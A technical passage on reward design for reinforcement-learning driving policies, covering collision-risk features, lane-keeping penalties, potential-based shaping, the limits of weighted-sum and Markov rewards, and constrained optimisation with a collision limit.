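Fixing the second fault requires a feature that changes before the crash, and distance is the most direct choice. A town-driving reward in Knox and colleagues' survey adds 0.02 for each metre of lengthwise distance to the nearest vehicle and 0.1 for each metre of sideways distance. When no vehicle is within 20 metres, it sets these distances to 20 and 3.5 metres, for a total of 0.75. A car can earn this by standing still on an empty street. Distance alone is also a poor measure of danger, because a five-metre gap that is comfortable in a car park is reckless on a motorway.

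*Time to collision* takes speed into account. It is the gap divided by the closing speed, or the time until two vehicles touch if neither changes course or speed. A typical reward subtracts something only when this time is below a threshold, and may subtract more as it gets shorter:

penalty = 1 / TTC if TTC is below the threshold, otherwise 0

Abouelazm and colleagues prefer time to collision over other risk measures because a small value nearly always means someone has to act immediately. A short distance or a short *headway* (the gap divided by the car's own speed) can also occur in situations that are not critical.

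However, a penalty based on time to collision does not discourage tailgating when both cars travel at the same speed. If two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, ten metres apart, the closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite and the penalty is zero. Suppose the front car then brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the rear car reacts a second later. By that time, the gap is 6 metres, the closing speed is 8 metres per second and the time to collision is 0.75 seconds, so braking equally hard will not prevent a crash. A headway penalty would have discouraged the tailgating from the start, because the headway was only a third of a second before the front car braked.

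Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, designed a risk feature that covers both cases. They started from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a framework that calculates how much distance a car needs if everything goes wrong. When one car follows another, the worst case is that the front car brakes as hard as it can while the one behind speeds up for its reaction time ρ and then brakes gently. The distance the follower needs is:

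r = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration, b is its gentlest braking, and B is the front car's hardest braking. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers during the reaction time ρ, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's braking distance. With the published settings (ρ = 0.3, a = 6, b = 4 and B = 8), the cars need 3.5 metres between them when both drive at 3 metres per second, and 7.4 metres when both drive at 6 metres per second.

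Another formula turns the actual gap into a penalty between 0 and 1. If only the lengthwise distance matters, it is:

penalty = [1 + (gap / r)⁴]⁻⁴

A gap of 4 metres gives a penalty of 0.02 at the lower speed and 0.72 at the higher one. The full feature also includes sideways distance, adds a second penalty with fixed clearances, and uses time to collision for vehicles on crossing paths. When several vehicles are nearby, the feature counts only the riskiest one.

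To test it, Abouelazm and colleagues trained cars in CARLA at seven junctions without traffic lights and evaluated them at three others. They began with a reward for progress and obeying traffic rules, then added terms for driving style (target speed, lane offset and comfort), and finally the risk feature. Each cell gives the percentage of test drives in half-density traffic, then in full-density traffic:

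| Reward | Collision | Left the road | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and progress | 42.5 / 61.9 | 23.2 / 16.7 | 34.2 / 21.2 |
| With driving style | 35.5 / 62.7 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 64.0 / 36.3 |
| With driving style and risk | 19.6 / 38.8 | 7.3 / 12.8 | 73.1 / 48.4 |

The risk feature prevented many collisions, but cars left the road more often, and the increase was about half as large as the fall in collisions. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the task. The risk penalty on the steps before the final one probably encouraged cars to swerve away from other vehicles, even off the road. The final penalties do not explain the increase, because the penalty for leaving the road is at least as large as the penalty for any collision.

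The other two rewards had no risk feature, so the comparison shows that some warning before a crash is useful, but not that this elaborate warning is better than plain time to collision or headway. The car also still crashed on a fifth of its drives in the easier traffic, which is very poor driving.

### Lane position

A lane indicator works like a collision flag. The roundabout reward subtracts 1 when the car's centre is more than two metres from its route, so a car 1.9 metres away gets the same reward as one exactly on the route. The car can move over for a cyclist without penalty, but the indicator does nothing to guide it back before it crosses the threshold.

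*Offset*, the distance from the lane centre, changes continuously. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models* subtracts the offset divided by the lane width from the reward, so a car on the lane marking loses 0.5 at every step and one halfway to the marking loses 0.25. A learning algorithm therefore gets useful information from every small steering correction. But the car also loses reward when it moves over for a good reason.

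Neither feature depends on where the car is pointing. A car that weaves across the lane can have the same average offset as one that drives straight but slightly off-centre. *Heading*, the angle α between the car and the lane, distinguishes the two. But heading cannot replace offset, because α is also zero for a car driving along the pavement parallel to the road.

How a designer converts the angle into reward also matters. Racing rewards often multiply speed by cos α, the share of the car's motion along the track. At 10 degrees this is 0.985, so the car loses only 1.5% of its speed reward. The reward for town driving with a target speed in Knox and colleagues' survey is much stricter. Its penalty grows in proportion to the angle and reaches its maximum of 0.5, half the largest possible speed reward, at 10 degrees. When the car has to turn at a junction, the penalty doesn't reach its maximum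 until 25 degrees.

The same reward subtracts up to 0.5 for offset, and this penalty can conflict with the one for heading, because a car that has drifted from the centre must turn away from the lane's direction to get back. A car one metre off-centre at 40 km/h loses 0.25 per step if it stays there. If it turns 5 degrees towards the centre, it needs about ten steps to return, losing 0.25 per step for heading and an average of 0.125 for offset, or about 3.75 in total. Returning is therefore worthwhile only if the car will stay in the lane for more than about 15 steps, or a second and a half. That is a sensible balance, but if the heading penalty were ten times as large, the car would have to stay in the lane for more than 100 steps, or ten seconds, to benefit from returning. A gentler angle would not reduce the total heading penalty, because halving the angle halves the penalty per step but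 doubles the number of steps.

In the junction experiment, the driving-style terms nearly eliminated road exits when the risk feature was absent. Abouelazm and colleagues added several terms at once, so the lane offset may not be the only cause, though it is the term most directly related to staying on the road.

### Outcomes and the behaviour thought to produce them

Knox and colleagues divide driving features into those that measure outcomes and those that reward behaviour thought to lead to good outcomes, which is called *reward shaping*. Collisions are outcomes because being hit by a car is bad in itself. Rewarding a car for staying centred in its lane is shaping, since hardly anybody would mind it being half a metre off-centre if the ride were just as safe, quick, legal and comfortable. Knox and colleagues cite two standard textbooks, one by Sutton and Barto and one by Stuart Russell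 and Peter Norvig, which both advise designers to reward what they want achieved and not how they think the system should achieve it.

Of the 19 papers surveyed, 13 used reward shaping, two arguably did, and four did not. Four of the 13 penalised distance from the lane centre. Others penalised changing lanes, steering away from straight ahead or getting close to other vehicles, and some rewarded overtaking. One penalised having the turn signal on. Such terms can discourage good driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, reduces the reward for moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

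Outcome measures can also compete with safety. A car penalized for the money it spends on fuel may hesitate to accelerate out of danger. Knox and colleagues argue that a correctly weighted fuel penalty is tiny next to the penalty for a collision, so it should rarely change what the car does. When it does, the car gives up a little of one real good for more of another, which makes the drive better overall, whereas giving up a real good for a better lane position can make the drive worse by every measure anyone cares about.

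Maximilian Jaritz and colleagues, in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), trained cars in a video game with the reward v · (cos α − d), where v is the car's speed, α is the angle between its heading and the road, and d is its distance from the middle of the road. If d is in metres, a car pointing along the road but one metre off-centre gets zero reward at any speed. The trained cars did not take the best path through the track, partly because, as the researchers wrote, "the car will always try to remain in the track center".

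Racing drivers use the whole width of the road because a wider arc allows a higher speed. Suppose a right-angled bend is 10 metres wide and its centre line has a radius of 20 metres. A driver who enters at the outer edge, touches the inner edge at the middle of the bend and leaves at the outer edge follows an arc with a radius of about 49 metres, ignoring the width of the car. The highest speed a car can hold through a bend grows with the square root of the radius, so the wider arc allows a speed 57% higher. A reward that subtracts d, the car's distance from the middle of the road, at every step penalises the car for taking that arc. Jaritz and colleagues also tried a version that subtracts only when the car is more than half a road width from the middle, which removes the penalty for using the road's full width.

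Shaping terms vary in how much harm they do. The roundabout reward subtracts half the square of the steering angle, although a car has to steer to get around a roundabout. At 0.3 radians (17 degrees) this penalty is only 0.045, while the speed term can add up to 5. Whether a term counts as shaping is also sometimes debatable. Keeping right is a habit in some places and a legal duty in others, and a near miss may injure nobody but still frighten the passengers.

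The more practical objection is that cars may not learn without such hints. The most important outcomes come at the end of a drive, which an untrained car may never reach. In the junction experiment, the driving-style terms raised the success rate from 34% to 64% in half-density traffic, and lane offset counts as shaping by Knox and colleagues' standard. Shaping can thus greatly help a car learn and still rule out the best driving, so measuring only how quickly a car improves may hide the damage.

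### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

There is a form of shaping that avoids this risk. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described it in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The designer first writes down the true reward. Then they choose a *potential* Φ, a function that gives each state a number for how promising it looks, and add the following bonus whenever the car moves from state s to state s′:

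F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a drive of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to:

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_T₋₁ = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a drive ends, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends only on where the car starts. Every policy's value from that starting point therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

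Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Any bonus that cannot be written in this way changes the best policy for some combination of environment and true reward. No other form of bonus is therefore safe if the designer knows nothing about how the environment works or what the true reward is.

To apply this to progress, let Φ be the number of metres covered and leave out discounting. A car that crashes halfway along a 1 km route collects 500 in bonuses on the way, then loses all 500 when the potential drops to zero at the crash. A car that arrives collects 1,000 and then loses 1,000. Both end with a total bonus of zero, so they differ only in the true reward. CARLA's original reward never deducts the points for metres covered, so a car that crashed halfway could keep 500 points. This makes progress part of the goal, rather than a hint that leaves the goal unchanged.

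Potential-based shaping could also have guided the racing car toward the track centre, with no net penalty for taking a wide line through a bend. If the potential Φ is minus the car's distance from the centre, the car loses reward as it moves out and regains it as it returns, but a penalty at every step keeps adding up for as long as the car is off-centre.

The guarantee covers which policies are best but not how fast the car learns, so a badly chosen potential can push its early learning in the wrong direction for a long time. The method also needs a true reward that the designer has specified separately, and none of the eight papers with shaping that Knox and colleagues examined closely had one. Only two of the eight mentioned their use of shaping, and only Jaritz and colleagues discussed its unwanted effects.

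### Missing and redundant features

If a reward has no feature for something, it scores all amounts of that thing equally. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that includes progress but has no feature for the passengers' experience. The car may learn to accelerate hard and with high *jerk* (the rate at which acceleration changes), because the reward penalises neither. The review by Abouelazm and colleagues lists nine publications, including CARLA's, whose rewards leave out comfort. It also found that rewards consistently left out fuel and other running costs. The section on what a fixed set of features cannot express covers how badly optimisation can exploit such a gap.

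Official statistics are no more complete. California requires companies to report how many miles their test cars drive per disengagement, which occurs when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. This figure covers only two of the eight attributes on Knox and colleagues' list, distance and one kind of undesirable event. It can also get worse as safety improves, because a careful safety driver who takes over early prevents collisions but lowers the figure.

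Adding features to cover every outcome can cause *redundancy*, in which two features measure the same outcome. Knox and colleagues describe a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for the cost of repairing the car. Both penalties count the damage a collision does to the car, although the first also covers harm to people and other property, and the second also covers ordinary wear.

This double counting can reverse the ranking of two crashes. Suppose one crash does $4,000 of damage to the car and harms nobody, while another does $6,000 of harm to a pedestrian and leaves the car intact. The second crash is worse, but if the collision penalty covers all harm and the repair penalty counts the car's damage again, the total penalty is $8,000 for the first and only $6,000 for the second. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm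 to other property, and damage to the car, then deleting the last part because the repair penalty already includes it.

Abouelazm and colleagues did something similar when designing their risk feature. Other researchers count headway as part of comfort, since passengers dislike tailgating, but Abouelazm's group left it out of their comfort term because the risk feature already covered it.

### Few or many, simple or precise

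With enough training, a reward with very few features can produce capable driving. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in a fast simulator with a reward that covers only collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal. They report that the reward needed almost no tuning. They compared the policy with PDM, a rule-based planner that generates 15 ways of following the lane at different speeds and picks the best.

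Their benchmark scores each drive from 0 to 100. Causing a collision, leaving the road or failing to reach the goal makes the score zero. A successful drive gets points for comfort (20%), alignment with the lane (50%) and staying near its centre (30%), none of which the simple reward measured. In 1,000 difficult scenarios with rule-based traffic, the trained policy averaged 46.7 and PDM 24.0. In 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios, which were mostly easier, PDM averaged 63.7 and the trained policy 58.8.

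This is good evidence that three features can be enough to learn how to deal with other traffic. It also fits the view that style features matter more in routine driving, but the scores combine failed drives with clumsy ones, so we can't tell how much each contributes. Distelzweig and colleagues say that the simple reward captures only high-level driving and ignores comfort and lane alignment. They got the best results by combining the two planners. PDM drives whenever it can find an acceptable path. Otherwise, the trained policy suggests actions, and the system ranks them by the benchmark's own score, which includes comfort and lane position. This raised the averages to 48.5 and 65.8.

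They also wrote a more complex reward with ten adjustable weights, which they used to create aggressive, normal and cautious traffic. More weights allow finer distinctions between driving styles, but ten weights also set 45 trade-offs, one for each pair of features, which makes the reward hard to check even if every feature is sensible.

Adding detail to a single feature has a similar drawback. A flag for following less than two seconds behind another vehicle is easy to explain, but at 30 metres per second it counts a gap of 59 metres as a fault and one of 61 metres as fine. It also treats a gap of 10 metres as no worse than one of 59. The risk feature from the junction experiment has no such jumps, but it needs 15 settings, including assumptions about how hard other drivers brake, and few people could predict the car's behaviour from them.

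When features are correlated, their weights are harder to interpret. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models* rewards metres of progress, with a weight of 1, and speed as a share of 80 km/h, with a weight of 0.1. On a straight road, progress per step is speed multiplied by step duration. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, a car at 80 km/h gets 2.2 for progress and 0.1 for speed. A designer who removed the speed term to slow the car would cut the reward for driving fast by less than 5%.

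## When no weighted sum of the goals gives the right ranking

A designer with good features and unlimited patience may still fail to find the right weights, because for some reasonable preferences there are none.

### Two coin flips

A passenger who cares only about whether a trip is fast and whether it ends in a crash might have to choose between two coin flips. With the first coin, heads means a fast, safe trip and tails means a slow trip that ends in a crash. With the second, heads means a fast trip that ends in a crash and tails means a slow, safe one. Both coins give a 50% chance of a fast trip and a 50% chance of a crash, so they differ only in which outcomes occur together.

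A weighted sum gives both coins the same score. If a fast trip adds a and a crash subtracts c, the averages are:

First coin: ½ × a + ½ × (−c) = (a − c) / 2

Second coin: ½ × (a − c) + ½ × 0 = (a − c) / 2

Now suppose that speed is worth nothing to the passenger after a crash, so that they value the four outcomes like this:

| | Safe | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0 |
| Slow | 0.6 | 0 |

The first coin is worth 0.5 on average and the second 0.3. The passenger prefers the first, and no values of a and c reproduce that preference.

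Fishburn (1965) studied the general case in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*. He assumed that the person has a *von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function*, which gives each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average number. He also assumed that every combination of levels of the goals is possible. He showed that if the person is also indifferent between all pairs of gambles like the two coins, their utility must be a sum with one term for each goal.

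For two goals the proof is short. Choose a reference outcome (x₀, y₀) and set its utility to zero. Indifference between a coin flip over {(x, y), (x₀, y₀)} and one over {(x, y₀), (x₀, y)} means that:

u(x, y) + u(x₀, y₀) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y)

u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y)

The first term on the right depends only on x and the second only on y. Conversely, anyone whose utility is such a sum is indifferent between the two gambles. Decision analysts call this indifference *additive independence*. The two terms can be any functions, so if a passenger prefers the first gamble, no weighted sum of speed and safety can represent that preference, even after rescaling each one separately, for example by squaring one of them.

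Additive independence is easy to confuse with the *independence axiom*, a separate condition about mixing gambles. A passenger can satisfy the axiom and still prefer the first coin. In 1995, Fishburn and Wakker called the axiom the most central idea in the theory of risk since the mid-20th century, and noted that it underlies decision analysis methods such as Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's.

How much this matters depends on the sizes involved. A weighted sum whose weight on speed is right for safe trips also adds 0.4 for speed on trips that end in a crash. If a crash lowers the reward by 50,000, as in the earlier example, an error of 0.4 will hardly ever change what the car does. The error is more serious when the goals are similarly important and worth little separately. A passenger who wants to sleep needs both gentle braking and steady steering, since either harsh braking or weaving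 will wake them. A weighted sum would give the car half the credit for fixing only one, although the passenger would still be awake.

The designer can fix this by adding a feature that equals 1 only when the ride is smooth in both respects. The section on what a fixed set of features cannot express covers rewards that lack such combined features.

### A compromise that the weights skip

Even when each goal is valuable by itself, a weighted sum can fail to select a good compromise. Imagine three policies, each of which gets the same speed and safety scores on every trip. A rushing policy scores 1 for speed and 0 for safety, a crawling policy scores 0 for speed and 1 for safety, and a moderate policy scores 0.4 for both. The moderate policy is *undominated*, which means that no other policy matches it on every goal while beating it on at least one.

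Give speed a weight of w and safety a weight of 1 − w. The weighted sums are:

Rushing: w

Moderate: 0.4

Crawling: 1 − w

Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the moderate policy never wins. A designer who slowly raises w from 0 to 1 will see the car crawl until w reaches 0.5 and rush after that. If the moderate policy scored (0.6, 0.6) instead, any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) explains that, in general, the curve formed by plotting the undominated policies may bend inwards in places, and no linear weighting favours the policies there.

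A good reply to this example is that the car could toss a coin before each trip to decide whether to rush or crawl. Its average scores would be (0.5, 0.5), which beats the moderate policy on both goals. Biasing the coin can produce any average on the straight line between two policies, which fills in all the dents. A designer who cares only about averages therefore loses nothing by ignoring the moderate policy.

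Weights still won't reliably produce the coin toss. At w = 0.5, rushing, crawling and every mixture of the two score exactly 0.5, so the reward doesn't favour a fair coin over rushing every time. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes the same point about goals that require some randomness, since there is always a policy without randomness that maximises a single reward.

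More fundamentally, each passenger takes only one trip, so none of them gets the average of (0.5, 0.5). Half get a fast trip with no safety margin, and the other half get a safe but extremely slow one.

### Utility of the average, or average utility

Researchers in *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, where each goal keeps its own reward, have names for these two points of view. Let u be a utility function that turns the scores for all goals into one number. The *scalarised expected return* first averages the scores over many trips and then applies u. The *expected scalarised return* applies u to each trip and then averages the results:

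Utility of the expected return: u( E[speed], E[safety] )

Expected utility of the return: E[ u(speed, safety) ]

Take a passenger who judges a trip by its weaker side, so that u is the lower of the two scores:

| Policy | Average scores | Utility of the expected return | Expected utility of the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Crawling | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
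| Moderate | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The coin toss is best by the first criterion and the moderate policy by the second. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that the two criteria lead to the same policies whenever the utility function is linear, so this disagreement cannot arise with a weighted sum.

The result does not depend on this particular u. *AETDICE* (2026) gives an example with three actions, where utility is the sum of the logarithms of two returns. Returns of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) reproduce its figures. A weighted sum with unequal weights selects (9, 1) or (1, 9), each with a utility of log 9, or about 2.2. The utility of the expected return is highest for an even mixture of those two actions, at log 25 (3.2), but each run of that mixture has a utility of only log 9. Expected utility is highest for the (4, 4) action, at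 log 16 (2.8).

The right criterion depends on what happens to the returns after a trip. According to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), a patient who gets only one course of treatment cares about expected utility, because good results for other patients don't make up for a bad result of their own. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) repeats the survey's rule of thumb that the utility of the expected return suits a policy that will run many times with returns that accumulate, while expected utility suits one that will run only a few times or whose returns don't accumulate.

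A car needs both the utility of the expected return and the expected utility of the return. The first suits fuel costs, because a taxi company can average them over a year. But a calm ride on Tuesday does not make Monday's ride any less frightening, so passenger welfare seems to require expected utility. Methods for expected utility are less developed. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) reports that most published algorithms use either linear weights or the utility of the expected return.

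Expected utility is harder to optimise because most reinforcement learning relies on the *Bellman equation*, which splits the value of a drive into the next reward plus the discounted value of everything after it. A non-linear utility function does not split this way. For example, suppose utility is the lower of two scores, and a car scores (0.4, 0) in the first half of a trip by hurrying along an empty road, then (0, 0.4) in the second half by hanging back in traffic. Each half has a utility of 0, but the whole trip scores (0.4, 0.4) and has a utility of 0.4. The best action in the second half therefore depends on what the car did in the first.

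### What a single Markov reward can express

The rewards considered so far are all weighted sums of given features. Researchers have studied whether another formula could work when the reward is *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. Most rewards in the driving literature have this form.

A designer might describe a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that each of these types includes tasks that no Markov reward can express in a given environment. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, deterministic policies and a fixed discount factor.

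One of their counterexamples can be adapted to driving. A car on a ring road passes a northern and a southern slip road in turn. At each, it can yield to merging traffic or keep its speed. The designer wants it to yield at exactly one and does not mind which. Let N₁ and N₀ be the total discounted reward for always yielding and never yielding at the northern slip road, and S₁ and S₀ the same for the southern one. The two acceptable policies score N₁ + S₀ and N₀ + S₁, and the two unacceptable ones score N₁ + S₁ and N₀ + S₀. By the same arithmetic that gave the two coins equal scores, both pairs add up to the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones.

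Abel and colleagues also found a fast algorithm that constructs a suitable reward for a given environment or determines that none exists. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and found some inexpressible sets in nearly every setting they tried. The share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Designers don't choose a car's goals at random, however, so these experiments are weak evidence of how often they would run into the problem. Abel and colleagues also showed that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even when no single reward works in both, which may matter more in practice.

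If a designer only wants one particular policy to rank first, some Markov reward will make it optimal, as long as the policy involves no chance and depends only on the current state, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. One way is to give a reward of 1 whenever the car does what the policy would do and 0 otherwise. This can make even the moderate policy optimal, although no weighting of speed and safety does. But the designer must already know the right action in every state, and so has little need for reinforcement learning.

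Training on a hard task rarely finds the best possible policy, so Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones that training might produce. Their first theorem covers any rule that ranks policies by their expected discounted total reward on each of several goals. If a single Markov reward gives the same ranking in the same environment, with the same discount factor, then some weighted sum of the goals' rewards also gives that ranking.

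This is because a policy's value under any Markov reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. If the ranking depends on these frequencies only through the totals for speed and safety, it must be linear in those totals. A more complex reward formula therefore cannot rank policies by the lower of their two totals, except in special cases, such as when the same total is lower under every policy. With similar exceptions, the theorem also rules out strict priorities and minimum standards, which the next section discusses.

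Their second theorem concerns attitudes to risk. Many people prefer a certain return of 5 to a 50% chance of 11 and otherwise nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model this by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to the total. The certain return is then worth √5, or about 2.24, and the gamble is worth half of √11, or about 1.66. Applying the square root to each step's reward does not have the same effect. Without discounting, four steps with a reward of 1 each still add up to 4, while the square root of their total is 2.

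Skalse and Abate proved that no other Markov reward has the right effect either. If two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Almost all practical work meets the condition on the discount factor. The requirement that the rankings match on all conceivable trajectories is more restrictive. In an environment shaped like a tree, where only one route leads to each state, a designer can reproduce any attitude to risk by placing suitable rewards at the ends of the branches. Skalse and Abate object that designing such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward fails in other environments.

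Goals about what a car *could* do raise a related problem. One example is the rule "always be able to stop within the distance you can see." A designer can write a reward for this rule in any one environment by working out which states satisfy it. But no single reward expresses the rule in every environment, because the same speed may be safe on dry tarmac and too fast on ice.

### Goals that discount the future differently

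The theorems above use the same discount factor for every goal. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows what happens when the factors differ. Someone can either work or play each day. Play gives 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, so its appeal is mostly immediate. Work gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives:

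Play forever: 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.00

Work forever: 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3.00

Play once, then work forever: 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 3.20

Play twice, then work forever: 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3.00 = 3.18

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But the same calculation gives the same answer tomorrow, so the person plays every day, which is the worst of the four plans. A taxi could likewise keep taking one more fare and never have its brakes checked.

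Pitis proved that this is a general problem. He assumes that each goal and the combined preference follow the axioms of expected utility, and that plans made today remain the preferred plans tomorrow. He also requires the combined preference to be indifferent between two options whenever every goal is, and the method to work for any set of goals and give each some influence. No combined preference over the ordinary states meets all these conditions, because it would need the same discount factor as every goal, even when the goals' discount factors differ.

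The conflict disappears if the goals have equal discount factors, or if each goal's weight is multiplied by its own discount factor at every step. With the second method, the weights after one day of play are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Another day of play followed by work is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, while working straight away is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the person starts work as planned. Tracking the weights adds only one number per goal to the state.

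It is debatable whether a car's goals should have different discount factors. Pitis leaves open whether one factor is correct for everyone. He also argues against sticking to the original plan forever, since that would mean always following the preferences held on the first day.

### The dispute over scalar reward

These results bear on the reward hypothesis, the claim that a single numerical signal can capture any goal. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton went further in *Reward is Enough* (2021), arguing that maximising reward is sufficient to explain intelligence and its associated abilities. Vamplew and colleagues quote them as saying that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of goals, different trade-offs over time, and both risk-seeking and risk-averse attitudes. Silver and colleagues regard multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases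 that do not usually generalise.

Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry. They grant that a weighted sum can combine several goals, but object that it cannot reach every compromise a person might want. They add that keeping the goals separate helps when priorities change, for example when a passenger is suddenly in a hurry. A system that has learned how its policies perform on each goal can adapt almost at once, while one trained only on the combined number has to learn again.

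Both arguments are sound, but neither shows that separate rewards remove the need for a single number. A car has to choose one action, so someone still has to specify how the scores combine. The utility function u specifies this. It is still disputed whether a reward given step by step can do the same.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the most precise answer. They start from a person's preferences between gambles over histories, where a history is everything that has happened so far, and ask what these preferences must be like for a reward to represent them. Four of their conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility:

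- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, this does not change when both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion.
- Continuity, the axiom behind the indifference points for crashes: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of the two matches it.

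These four are enough for a reward that can depend on the whole history. At each step, the reward is the increase in the utility of the trip so far, and the increases add up to the utility of the complete trip. On the trip with the empty road and the traffic, the moderate policy's lower score stays at 0 in the first half and rises to 0.4 in the second, so the car gets 0 and then 0.4. A car that rushes throughout gets 0 in total. The moderate policy, which no weights could select, therefore ranks first under a single reward, and the car only has to keep running totals of speed and safety. For more complicated preferences, it might have to remember the whole history, which Bowling and colleagues acknowledge may be more than any real system can do.

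A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Putting the same step before two possible futures may weaken the preference between them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, but must not create a preference where there was none. A Markov reward can express a set of preferences exactly when they satisfy all five axioms, provided that γ may vary from step to step.

The passenger who judges a trip by its weaker side breaks the fifth axiom. On its own, a stretch that scores (0, 0.4) is no better than one that scores (0.4, 0), because the lower score is 0 in both. But after a first half that scores (0.4, 0), the first stretch gives a total utility of 0.4 and the second gives 0. Multiplying the original difference of 0 by any factor cannot produce this difference of 0.4. The car on the ring road breaks the same axiom, and the fix is again to add the relevant history to the state,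 in this case whether the car yielded at the last slip road.

Giving the reward memory of a single trip doesn't help it express the utility of the expected return, because that objective breaks the independence axiom. If rushing and crawling are equally good, independence implies that a coin toss between them is no better than either, but in the table above the coin toss scores 0.5 while rushing and crawling each score 0. Someone with this preference could treat a year of trips as one long history, apply u to the yearly totals and alternate between fast and slow trips. Using yearly totals makes sense for fuel but much less sense for fear.

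So Silver and colleagues are right that one number can represent risk aversion and changing trade-offs, if the reward can draw on enough of the past. Abel and colleagues, Skalse and Abate, and Pitis show that a reward based only on the car's ordinary state often cannot. Other ways of specifying tasks also have gaps. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives one ranking of policies that temporal logic can express and Markov rewards cannot, and another for which the reverse is true. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that Markov rewards also have a computational advantage, because they suit the efficient step-by-step calculations that many planning and learning algorithms rely on.

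Completeness may be the hardest axiom to defend for driving. Bowling and colleagues give the example of an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, timeliness and energy use. Their theorem guarantees a suitable reward only if the designer can compare every possible pair of gambles over trips. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that accepting the reward hypothesis means ruling out goals that people cannot compare or measure on a common scale. A designer may have no view on how many minutes of delay are as bad as one frightened passenger, but any reward that covers both will imply an answer.

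## Constraints, priorities, products and adjustable weights

A designer may not know how many minutes of delay are as bad as one crash, but may still know how many crashes are too many. The designer can then set a limit on crashes instead of using a single fixed weighted sum. Other options are to rank the goals, multiply their scores, or train a policy that lets designers change the goals' weights later.

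### A limit on collisions

Let P(π) be the expected progress of a policy π, C(π) its expected number of collisions, and d the most collisions the designer will accept. The *constrained* problem is:

maximise P(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

The usual way to solve it is through the *Lagrangian*, which moves the limit into the quantity that the algorithm maximises:

L(π, λ) = P(π) − λ · (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

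The algorithm alternates between two steps. It improves the policy for the current value of the multiplier λ, then raises λ if the car had too many collisions and lowers it if the car had fewer than the limit allows:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (C(π) − d))

Here η controls the size of the change. While λ stays fixed, λd is constant, so the car learns from an ordinary weighted sum, progress minus λ times collisions. The multiplier λ is therefore a weight on collisions, which the algorithm finds from the limit.

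Suppose that only three policies are available:

| Policy | Completed trips per 1,000 | Collisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 700 | 1 |
| Normal | 900 | 5 |
| Hasty | 960 | 20 |

The designer allows 5 collisions per 1,000 trips, and η is 0.1. With λ = 0, the hasty policy scores highest. It exceeds the limit by 15 collisions, so λ rises to 1.5, then 3, then 4.5. At λ = 4.5, the hasty policy scores 960 − 4.5 × 15 = 892.5 and the normal policy scores 900, so the car switches to the normal policy. That policy has exactly 5 collisions, so λ stops changing. The designer didn't have to find a weight, though any weight between 4 and 50 would have selected the same policy.

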